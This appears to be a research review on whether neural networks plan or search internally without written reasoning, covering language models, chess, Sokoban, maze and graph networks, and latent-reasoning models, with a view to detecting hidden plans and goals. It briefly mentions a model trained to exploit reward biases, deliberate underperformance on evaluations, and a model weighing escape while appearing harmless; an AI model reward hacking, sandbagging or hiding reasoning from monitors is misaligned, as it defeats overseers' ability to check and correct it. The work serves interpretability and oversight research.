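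### Why planning comes late and in pieces

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the word it is planning and also learn what that word requires of the text before it. These requirements differ from task to task, so learning that "accountant" needs "an" doesn't help a model lead up to "rabbit".

A small model may use its limited capacity on simpler ways to improve its predictions. Planning ahead to choose between "a" and "an" is worth learning early because articles are far more common than couplets in the training text. Models therefore learn planning abilities piecemeal, with no single mechanism behind them, though the circuits often share a pattern in which features for a planned word activate features for what must come before it.

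The Qwen-3 results are some evidence against johnswentworth's argument that training favours one compact routine that can serve many goals, because training at these sizes seems to have produced separate mechanisms for separate tasks. Training may still favour a shared routine in larger models or when it is more varied, but these results show no sign of one. Separate mechanisms could also make planning harder to detect, since a method that recognises the circuit for "an" might not recognise planning in a couplet.

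The usual way of training language models may also reduce the pressure to plan. During pretraining, a model predicts each next word of a text that somebody else wrote. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still receives "an" as input when predicting the next word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning it usually does, because it learns from text it generated itself. Hanna and Ameisen think reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, but they did not test this. If they are right, a small model with a lot of reinforcement learning might be a better testbed than a larger one without it.

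### How far models get without writing

Another approach is to forbid written reasoning and measure which problems a model can still solve. This works on models whose internals outsiders can't inspect, but it gives only indirect evidence about how they reach their answers.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a path-finding task that is hard to solve with shortcuts. For example, three corridors of equal length might lead from a junction, one through A, B and C, another through D, E and F, and the third through G, H and I. A model asked to reach F must immediately name the first step, D. There is no clue near the junction, so a model that cannot trace the connection between D and F will be right only a third of the time.

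The researchers trained each model on corridors of only one length and rewarded only the final answer, so it could not learn short routes first and build up to longer ones. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to handle three steps. The vastly larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning (further training on the task). GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven. These figures are generous, since a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of corridors.

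When the researchers trained a model to write out its steps, it solved routes of 20 steps, the longest they tried, after only 20 training updates. The difficulty is therefore in learning to do the task without writing out the steps. Models trained on five steps could go on to handle up to eight, even though training directly on six, seven or eight steps had failed completely. Saparov and colleagues had earlier taught small transformers to do at least 15 steps without writing them out, by mixing short and long problems. The depth of internal planning therefore depends a great deal on how developers train a model. It could increase suddenly after a change in the training data, even if the model stays the same size.

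The tiny transformer's attention also suggests how it solved the task. With three or more corridors, the successful versions concentrated on the route back from the destination, from F to E and from E to D. This is look-ahead along a single line and doesn't require comparing the corridors, so even a task that looks like a search through several routes need not produce a search. The version with two corridors may be an exception, because the model could follow one and choose the other if the first did not lead to the destination.

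Questions that require combining facts are a less artificial test. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) reports that models trained on invented facts could not combine two of them without writing out their reasoning. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, so some silent reasoning was possible.

Newer models do better with facts they already know. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. To answer, a model has to recall that the number is 37 and then recall the winner for 1937. GPT-4 got 9.7% of such two-step questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of three-step questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt could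 not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly and used a workaround, so there is a small chance that its scores are too high.

Gemini's score on three-step questions also rose from 18% to 34% when Greenblatt added filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after each question. The numbers added no useful information, but they gave the model more token positions in which to compute. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview describes a similar but limited benefit. It explains that the extra computation has to be almost entirely parallel, so filler cannot make the chain of steps longer.

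That limit may matter less for search than for long deductions, since a transformer can assess different candidates at different token positions. Nobody has shown that models use filler tokens this way, but it would be worth testing.

GPT-6 Astra is the most capable model in these tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts its time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people that long. The UK AI Security Institute arrived at a similar figure, 30 minutes, using only mathematics problems.

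The estimate is rough because much of the test was too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. On the short-answer tasks, this lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes. A commenter asked what justified the assumption, since the curve fitted to the real data did not predict it. The reply was that Astra already does poorly on some much shorter puzzles, so success on very long ones is hard to believe.

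Astra's scores on individual tasks are more informative about search than the overall figure. It followed chains of ten lookups without an error, far beyond what earlier models managed on Greenblatt's questions, although looking things up may be easier than recalling them. It solved 78% of chess puzzles but only 31% of sudoku problems and 15% of KenKen, a number puzzle in which the digits in each block must also satisfy a sum. People often solve sudoku and KenKen by trying a number, following the consequences and backing out if they reach a contradiction. Astra's low scores on them suggest that following a long chain is easier for it than keeping track of alternatives. This evidence is only suggestive, because the puzzles differ in other ways, and a strong chess player can recognise many good moves without calculating.

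A time horizon of half an hour does not mean that Astra plans for the equivalent of half an hour, because people are slow at arithmetic and recalling facts, and a model may do both almost instantly. One commenter nevertheless worried that even four minutes would be enough for a person to consider whether to escape and how to look harmless while doing it. Another thought that competent companies could still monitor such a model if the estimate was accurate and the model had not deliberately underperformed.

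### Unwritten steps in the Claude models

Scores cannot show what a model does internally between receiving a question and answering it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic examined the internal workings of its own models. It mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds words that an activation is likely to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, it uses the matrix

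$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here h_{ℓ,t} is the activations in layer ℓ at token position t, and h_{final,t'} is those in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_{ℓ,t} would alter h_{final,t'}. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts so that it captures what an activation generally leads the model to say, rather than its effect in one sentence. They then multiply an activation by the averaged matrix and apply the model's usual last step, which turns activations into scores for words, to get a ranked list of words.

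When a model is given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Haiku and 70% in Sonnet and Opus. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, so the "spider" direction was not just encoding the number 8.

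Longer chains are visible too. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 shows the intermediate results 21 and 42, then the answer 49, in successively later layers of a single forward pass.

Planning appears in a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens already shows "fight", and the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" meets Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning, which the Qwen-3 models mostly failed in couplets. This is a single example, and the word that changed was right next to the rhyme. But together with the "rabbit" experiment, it suggests that Claude models plan rhymes in a way that the largest Qwen-3 model in the study rarely did. Size may explain the difference, but the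 models also differ in their training.

One experiment comes closer to a choice between alternatives. The model saw a record of earlier choices between A and B and a statement that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, then had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one the model then followed appeared strongly in the lens. Swapping the contents for "repeat" and "switch" reversed its decision. The experiment showed that the selected option was represented and affected the decision, but it did not identify a process that scored the two options. A rule such as "switch if sad" would have been enough to produce these results.

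The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token position, except those for words the model was about to say. The model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when they did this over a wide range of layers. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less if it could write out its working, which fits the idea that written and internal reasoning can substitute for each other.

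The lens could be useful for finding goals as well as plans. In a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward system, it showed the words "reward" and "bias". But it can only detect concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the part of the activations it describes accounts for at most 10% of their variation. Some computations don't use that part at all. For example, Sonnet has to keep track of line length to break text at the right width, yet no numbers appear in the lens when it does this. If a model compared plans in a specialised circuit like that, the lens might show the plan it chose but not the search that led to it.

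### The models outsiders can examine

The clearest evidence of multi-step internal reasoning comes from models whose internals only their developers can access. Outside researchers can send questions to Claude or GPT-6 Astra, but they cannot read or change the models' activations.

According to Hanna and Ameisen, circuit research on open models with more than 8 billion parameters is still rare, and their study, which traced circuits in models of up to 14 billion, was the largest of its kind. They tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3's performance but did not trace its circuits. Circuit tracing needs substitute components called transcoders, which have to be trained separately for each model, and few exist for large open models. Computing power was not the main obstacle, since one high-end graphics processor could run their experiments in about a day.

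The Jacobian lens may narrow this gap, because it requires a model's weights but no transcoders. Readouts for some open models are available on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. Hanna and Ameisen are also encouraged by a similarity between the circuits for two-step reasoning in Claude and in Gemma 2, a Google model with only 2 billion parameters.

That similarity concerns a mechanism both models have, so it cannot help with one that exists only in the larger model. Anyone with access to GPT-6 Astra can confirm that it solves most chess puzzles without writing anything down, but only OpenAI can check whether it compares several moves before choosing one.

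## Networks trained on games, mazes and graphs as stand-ins

Leela Chess Zero is far smaller than GPT-6 Astra and only plays chess, but outsiders can download it and study its activations. Researchers use networks like Leela to practise looking for internal search. They choose a task that is hard to do well without planning, train a network on it or use an existing one, and look for a plan in its activations.

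Games, mazes and graphs are convenient because researchers know the right answer. A chess puzzle has one best line of play, and a simple program can find every path through a graph. In a game, researchers can also check whether the network goes on to make the moves that a probe predicted. With a language model, researchers often don't know what a correct description of its plan would look like.

### Two turns ahead in chess

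Leela is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines the network with a separate program that searches a tree of possible moves. Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass and still has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens, so each square has its own activations and researchers can examine what the network stores at a given square.

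Leela may choose many moves by heuristics alone. To find positions that need look-ahead, the researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong, since it might not represent the best line at all. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Each player's turn counts as a move in the paper, so the rook move is the third.

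The researchers patched activations one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much this reduced the log odds of the correct first move:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}.$$

Here p and p′ are the probabilities Leela gives the correct move before and after patching. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands gave an average Δ of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The square that differed between the two boards and the landing square of the first move also mattered, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

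Transformers move information between positions through components called attention heads, and Leela has 360 of them. One head often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to the landing square of the first. Deleting this connection, one of about 1.5 million in Leela's attention heads, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Deleting all 4,095 of the head's other connections had a much smaller effect.

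Other heads follow how a piece moves, for example by linking squares a knight's move apart. The researchers kept these heads from carrying information away from the third move's landing square, so that the network could represent the move but not work out its consequences. In puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

A probe on Leela predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe was not computing the move by itself.

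These effects are large but uneven. Jenner told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that some puzzles showed no effect, even after the filtering. The filter also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, and the results are weaker when it lands on a different square.

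The researchers kept only puzzles with one clearly best line, which removed the positions where a comparison between lines would be easiest to see. Leela might follow one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line turns out badly, which would be look-ahead without search.

### Does Leela weigh alternatives?

Cruz tested directly whether Leela compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two good lines that Leela favored almost equally. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as expected if Leela evaluates each first move partly by what follows. The head that carries information back from the third move also seemed to handle each line separately.

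Jenner told Filan about an unpublished test that suggests the same conclusion. In a few positions, either of two first moves led to checkmate. When the researchers interfered with one of them, Leela still rated the position as winning. When they interfered with both, the rating fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects, as if Leela had been rating the position by the better of the two lines. The researchers never found a way to repeat this over many puzzles.

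Leela probably runs a narrow form of search, though the evidence that it compares options is weaker than the evidence that it looks ahead. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. He also found signs of the fifth and seventh moves in the activations, though those of the seventh were faint. Different attention heads seemed to handle lines that end in checkmate and lines that don't, so a detector built around one of these heads would miss some of the network's look-ahead.

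In many puzzles, one of Leela's intermediate layers favors the correct move but the final output does not. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* using a version of the logit lens, a method that shows which move the network would choose if its later layers added nothing. With much the same filters as Jenner's team, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves.

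Look-ahead worked normally in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had its usual effect, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy. Leela also outputs an estimate of its chance of winning, and in 97% of these puzzles that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a learned preference for safe play, which dominates in the last layers. The correct move was usually a check or a capture, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, but Leela mostly chose a quiet move. When the researchers steered the network to respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In these positions, the preference conflicts with the training objective. Leela is trained to match the results of its search program, which would have given the correct move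 93% of the weight on average. Safe play is presumably right in most of the positions Leela trained on, and the preference carries over to the few where it is wrong.

In this case, a detector that read Leela's plan from its look-ahead would have correctly identified the plan but predicted the wrong move. Similarly, finding a harmful plan in a model's activations would not prove that the model would carry it out.

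### Building a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a kind of network that learns Sokoban by reinforcement learning without being given a model of the game, and several studies have examined it.

The usual version has three layers, which run three times for each move with the same weights, and it keeps its activations from one move to the next. The network can therefore reuse a routine without learning it again and work on a plan over many moves. This removes two of the obstacles to search in an ordinary transformer.

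In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained such a network with 1.29 million parameters. When they made it wait six steps before its first move, it solved an extra 4.7% of the levels, and the gain was larger on levels with long solutions. On the levels it could solve only by waiting, the network tended to push its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

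The network also takes extra steps that give it more time to compute. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Most of these circles occur in the first few steps of a level, and making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early ones. When the researchers replaced circles with waits of the same length, the network then followed the same course for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels.

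Probes suggest that the network uses this time to improve its plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions form a map of arrows from the boxes to the targets. During the extra thinking steps, the map came to match the network's later actions more closely, so the plan is often still incomplete when the first move is due.

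The maps also suggested how the plan develops. Arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often along several routes at once. In some levels, an obvious route appeared first and was then replaced by a longer one that worked.

To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. For each possible prediction k, such as "right" or "never", a probe has a vector w_k. The researchers added these vectors to the activations g at chosen squares (x, y):

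$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k.$$

The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The network then took the long route in 90–99% of cases when moving by itself and in 56–81% when pushing a box, depending on the layer. Vectors from random probes succeeded in 4–34% of cases.

Bush's team also probed snapshots of the network from the first 50 million steps of training. The probes became more accurate as the benefit from extra thinking time grew, so a researcher with the right probe could have watched planning develop.

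### How the Sokoban network chooses a route

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues considered the evidence for a plan conclusive but found very little evidence of search. They could not find two plans represented at the same time, or anything that decided between them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found both in the same network by inspecting its activations and weights directly instead of relying on probes.

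The network's activations form grids, called channels, that match the layout of the board. Many channels stand for one direction of movement. If the "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the network plans to push a box to the right from there. The network uses these channels to build its plan:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate the first few squares of possible paths.
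2. Other weights extend each path a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can take over.
4. If two paths lead away from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

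The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When they cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. In a separate test, they repeatedly erased what the 59 channels involved in planning had stored from earlier steps. The success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

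This is internal search because the network represents several routes, strengthens or weakens them according to where they lead, and selects one. The account is detailed enough to predict the effect of changing the network. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. They found the same main mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

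Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist, and note that this network's values differ from its reward. Training penalised every step, but a path's activation does not weaken with the path's length. The network tends to take short routes because paths grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects a box to a target first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

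That complicates the comparison with the mesa-optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues defined, which have an explicitly represented objective. The network does represent where boxes should go, but its preference for short routes comes from the way its search runs. A detector that read only the path activations would find where the boxes should go but miss the preference for short routes. Missing it is harmless here, but a more capable system could have other preferences that exist only in the way its search runs.

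### A maze network with more than one goal

Hubinger's example of the red doors has a real counterpart in a network that learned to find cheese in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained it on mazes in which the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. When they placed the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studied what determines whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances in the maze were enough to predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers controlled for path length. The network seems more likely to go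 to cheese that is close in a straight line, even when the walls make the path long.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, that track the position of the cheese. They set a single activation in one of these channels to a high value and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

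This resembles johnswentworth's proposal to retarget a search by changing its goal, but the retargeting worked only partly. The network was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner. Changing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than changing one. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Subtracting a "cheese vector" from the activations made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the vector did not make it more likely.

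Researchers can therefore use the maze network to practice finding goals, and Colognese and Jose built a goal detector for networks of this general kind. The network is less useful for practice at finding search, because Mini and colleagues studied where it goes, not how it works out the path. Their findings also pose a problem for any method that reports one goal per model, because this small network has at least two, and which one it pursues depends on the maze.

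### Transformers that search graphs

Researchers have to study chess, Sokoban and maze networks with whatever training those networks received. A graph task gives them more control, because they can generate unlimited examples and remove shortcuts. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a starting point, a goal and a list of one-way connections between points. The network had to name the next point on a path to the goal.

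Performance depended heavily on the training examples. In random graphs, the goal is usually only a step or two away, and a network trained on these did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. The researchers then balanced the examples so that every distance was equally common and heuristics did not help. A six-layer network trained on the balanced set was almost perfect at up to 20 steps, the most that fit into its input. When they trained it on distances of up to 12 steps, it also managed 13 and 14, but no more.

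To find out how the network did this, the researchers disturbed its attention connections one by one and traced which ones affected the answer. They did not have to guess the algorithm beforehand. They found that the network works on every point in the graph at once. For each point, it stores a set of other points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. For example, if the network has stored that point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer can add that point 5 is reachable from point 1.

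The sets can therefore grow very quickly. If each layer doubles the distance covered, a network with L layers can look about

$$d \approx 2^{L}$$

steps ahead, or 64 steps with six layers. A transformer's limited depth is thus less of an obstacle to search than it would be if the network had to follow a path one step per layer.

Learning the algorithm is harder than running it, though. The networks had more trouble learning the task as the graphs got larger, and adding parameters did not help. Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but the networks still struggled with larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues concluded that larger transformers would not learn to search robustly through standard training alone.

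Current language models search well in writing, so that conclusion was too pessimistic about search in general. It may still apply to search within a forward pass, since even the largest models that Xu and colleagues tested managed only a few steps without writing.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes a similar sensitivity to the training data. The task was to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. A simplified transformer with L layers has the capacity to handle graphs whose farthest connected points are up to 3^L steps apart. A one-layer network could learn the algorithm when this distance was at most three steps in the training graphs. When the limit was two steps, it struggled to learn it, and when the limit was four, it began to rely on a heuristic for the graphs it could not handle.

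Varied training therefore does not always favour search. A network can revert to heuristics when tasks are too hard for it, so researchers who want a stand-in that searches have to match task difficulty to network size.

Another way to get a network to search is to train it on the output of a search algorithm. According to Saparov's team, several earlier studies found that transformers can learn to imitate such algorithms but do not fully match them. Leela is partly an example of this kind of training, since it learns to predict the results of its search program. Nobody built look-ahead into the network, but it arose under unusually strong training pressure to reproduce what a search would find.

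### Is search in a game too specialised?

Activation patching and probes were enough to find look-ahead in Leela, though Jenner had expected to need new techniques. He had no previous experience in interpretability, and the project took him about three to four months of full-time work. The evidence of search was fairly easy to find, but the network's algorithm remained mostly unknown. Jenner had assumed that finding such evidence would also mean understanding the network.

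Even so, Jenner considers the results only mildly useful for AI safety. Any search in Leela would be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics. It could work without representing the goal of winning, because the network might just have learned which positions are good. He thinks Leela is unlikely to have a separate goal that researchers could read off or replace, and search with such a goal is the kind that most worries people who study mesa-optimizers.

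The other networks also differ from general-purpose search in important ways:

| Network | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| Leela | A separate goal that could be replaced, as far as anyone knows |
| Sokoban network | The ability to plan for anything except getting boxes onto targets |
| Maze network | A demonstrated search process, and a single consistent goal |
| Graph transformer | A goal of its own, and a way to search without covering the whole graph |

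The graph transformer comes closest to accepting any goal, since the goal is part of its input. But it can cover every point only because the graphs are small. Shah argued that a system planning in the real world has far too many options to cover and would need heuristics to narrow them down. Sokoban comes closest to a complete search, but Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. They found signs of planning in a Sokoban network that does not reuse its layers and in a network that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

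These tasks also make plans unusually easy to find. Leela has a set of activations for every square of the board, and the Sokoban network's channels have the same layout as the game, so researchers could guess where a future move would be stored and what a probe should look for. A language model planning a research project or an escape would have no board to guide those guesses. Jenner told Filan that chess is unusually clean and that internal planning in a language model might look quite different. The success of existing tools on games is therefore weak evidence that they would work on language models.

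### Using known plans to calibrate tools

The reason to keep studying these networks is that they show how an interpretability tool can go wrong. In 2024, for example, probes of a Sokoban network revealed a plan but no competition between plans. Direct inspection of the same network later found that competition. If this had happened in a language model, researchers might have concluded that the model did not search, and nobody would have been able to correct them.

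False alarms are easier to measure too. Random vectors redirected the Sokoban network in up to a third of cases, so a 30% success rate in a similar experiment on a language model would mean very little without a comparison to random vectors. A convincing result can also be incomplete. In the maze network, the 11 cheese channels looked like the network's representation of its goal, but moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect than editing those channels did.

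Jenner thinks filtering inputs with a weaker model also has uses outside games, because it directs attention to whatever lets the stronger model do better. Researchers could give the same problems to a small and a large language model, keep those that only the large one solves without writing out its reasoning, and look for the components responsible. They would not need to know in advance what form the planning takes, but they would still have to work out whether they had found planning or something else, such as better recall.

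A tool's failure on one of these networks is more informative than its success. If a tool cannot find the Sokoban network's plans, which are laid out square by square in a network of 1.29 million parameters, it is unlikely to find a plan in a frontier language model. But the test is easy to pass, because the researchers already knew what a plan would look like and roughly where it would be.

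## Models that reason in hidden states as a preview of later systems

Most language models, unlike the Sokoban network, do not run the same layers repeatedly. If later models repeat layers over many hidden steps, the main architectural obstacle to internal search will be gone, and search could move from the written chain of thought into the activations.

Small language models that reason in hidden states already exist, and anyone can download them. They feed their activations back into themselves for several steps instead of writing text. They are far weaker than frontier models, but researchers can use them to test how well their tools work on this design.

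### Two kinds of loop

A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. The best-studied example is Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping and colleagues released in 2025. It has two opening layers P, four shared layers R and two closing layers C. For an input x, it computes

$$e=P(x),\qquad h_i=R(h_{i-1},\,e)\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,K.$$

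Each step updates the state h_i and uses e to reintroduce the original input so that it isn't lost. After K steps, the final layers turn the state into a prediction of the next token. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) counts 2 + 4K + 2 layers of computation, so 30 steps amount to 124 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

Whoever runs Huginn chooses K. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, reports that Huginn's scores on a test of everyday common sense level off after about eight steps, while its scores in mathematics and programming keep improving. He also describes separate experiments in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step problems. This is what one would expect if the extra steps give a model more time to run a procedure rather than more capacity to store facts.

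A continuous-thought model adds its hidden steps along the text instead. Where an ordinary model would turn its last-layer activations into a word and read that word back, this kind feeds in the activations themselves:

$$h_t=F_\theta\big(E(x),\,e_1,\dots,e_t\big)_{\text{last}},\qquad e_{t+1}=g(h_t).$$

Here E(x) is the question encoded as vectors, F is the transformer, and h_t is its last-layer activations at the latest position. In COCONUT, the best-known method, g leaves the activations unchanged. In CODI, g is a small two-layer network. After a fixed number of hidden steps, often six, the model writes its answer.

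Both methods start from an existing language model and rely on written reasoning during training. COCONUT first trains the model to write out its steps, then replaces them with hidden steps one at a time. CODI trains the hidden-reasoning model alongside a version that writes out its steps, and pushes the two versions' activations closer together at a key token.

Shibo Hao, who led the work on COCONUT, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that a model that reasons in hidden states can remain uncertain until it answers, because it doesn't have to choose words as it reasons. So far this has not made such models better in general. COCONUT answered 34% of elementary mathematics problems correctly, compared with 43% for a model that wrote out its reasoning, though COCONUT used about a third as many tokens.

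### Huginn changes its answer

Huginn is unusually easy to read because its developers varied the number of steps at random during training. The closing layers therefore learned to work with the state after any step. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, applied them after every step:

$$p_i=\operatorname{softmax}\big(C(h_i)\big).$$

This gives the probabilities that Huginn would have output if it had stopped at step i. Most other readouts, such as the logit lens, only estimate a model's prediction partway through its computation.

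Cui and Ye wrote 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each question had one version with plausible wrong answers, one with obviously unrelated wrong answers and one with no correct answer. They ran each version in 25 random orders, for 30 steps each time.

One question is what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish. Huginn's probabilities are roughly even at first. Then "fish" becomes the most probable answer, and later "echinoderm", the correct answer, becomes more probable than "fish".

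The researchers call the early part of such a run exploration. It ends when the probabilities have almost stopped changing, which they define as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{i+1}\,\|\,p_i)\le 0.01$$

for three steps in a row, where D_KL measures how far the probabilities have moved since the previous step. Exploration took 54% more steps with plausible wrong answers than with unrelated ones. (The abstract says that easy options shorten exploration by 54%, but going from the longer figure to the shorter one is a reduction of about 35%.) When no option was correct, Huginn remained uncertain for all 30 steps.

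Cui and Ye define backtracking as one option leading for at least three steps before a different one leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. Huginn backtracked in 32% of cases with plausible options. In 72% of these reversals, it abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their figures for the three wrong answers add up to 100%, so a third would be a fairer baseline, though the effect is large either way.

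Huginn was 34% more accurate when it backtracked than when it didn't, but it moved to the correct answer in only 52% of reversals. The accuracy comparison is between different runs, so backtracking may not have caused the whole difference.

### Does a change of answer amount to search?

Cui and Ye conclude that Huginn searches, but it selected only from candidates that the researchers supplied. It did not have to generate a plan or predict its outcome. One candidate's probability overtook another's, whereas a search algorithm that backtracks returns to an earlier choice and tries another branch.

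A simpler process could produce the same curves without the network ever examining a candidate and rejecting it. Suppose Huginn retrieves loose associations in its early steps and more specific facts in later ones, and keeps a running total of the support for each option. "Fish" would lead at first because it resembles the question, and "echinoderm" would overtake it once Huginn retrieved the relevant fact. Plausible wrong answers would take longer to fall behind because they start with more support.

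Even the exploration phase is ambiguous, because a network that has not yet computed anything useful also gives every option a similar probability. Averaging over 25 random orders adds to the ambiguity, because the options' average probabilities would still be similar if Huginn began by favouring whichever option came first.

The evidence from Sokoban was stronger because the researchers intervened on the competing routes. Cui and Ye read Huginn's states but did not alter them, so they could not show whether the options suppress one another or how Huginn scores them. Huginn may be searching among answers, but there is least evidence for evaluation, the part of search that would reveal an objective.

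### Several paths in one vector

The dispute about continuous-thought models concerns a more ambitious kind of search, in which a model extends several partial paths at once. A vector can be a mixture of other vectors, so one hidden step might represent several paths, which researchers call superposition. The model would then not need a separate copy of the search mechanism for each path.

The usual test is ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words. In a simple example, every dax is a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax. The model must decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. This is a small graph search in which "wug" leads to the answer and "zug" is a dead end. Hao and colleagues decoded several branches from COCONUT's early hidden steps and interpreted them as a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time.

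Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for superposition under three training regimes. They began with Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training. It replaces each written reasoning token with a weighted average of possible tokens:

$$\tilde e_t=\sum_k p_{t,k}\,e_k,$$

where e_k is the input vector for token k and p_{t,k} is the probability the model gives it. When the researchers swapped one of these mixtures for its most likely token, the activations of the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B hardly changed. Their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. There was little to lose, since most mixtures consisted almost entirely of one token. When the model did hesitate, it was often between prepositions or punctuation marks, which has nothing to do with comparing plans.

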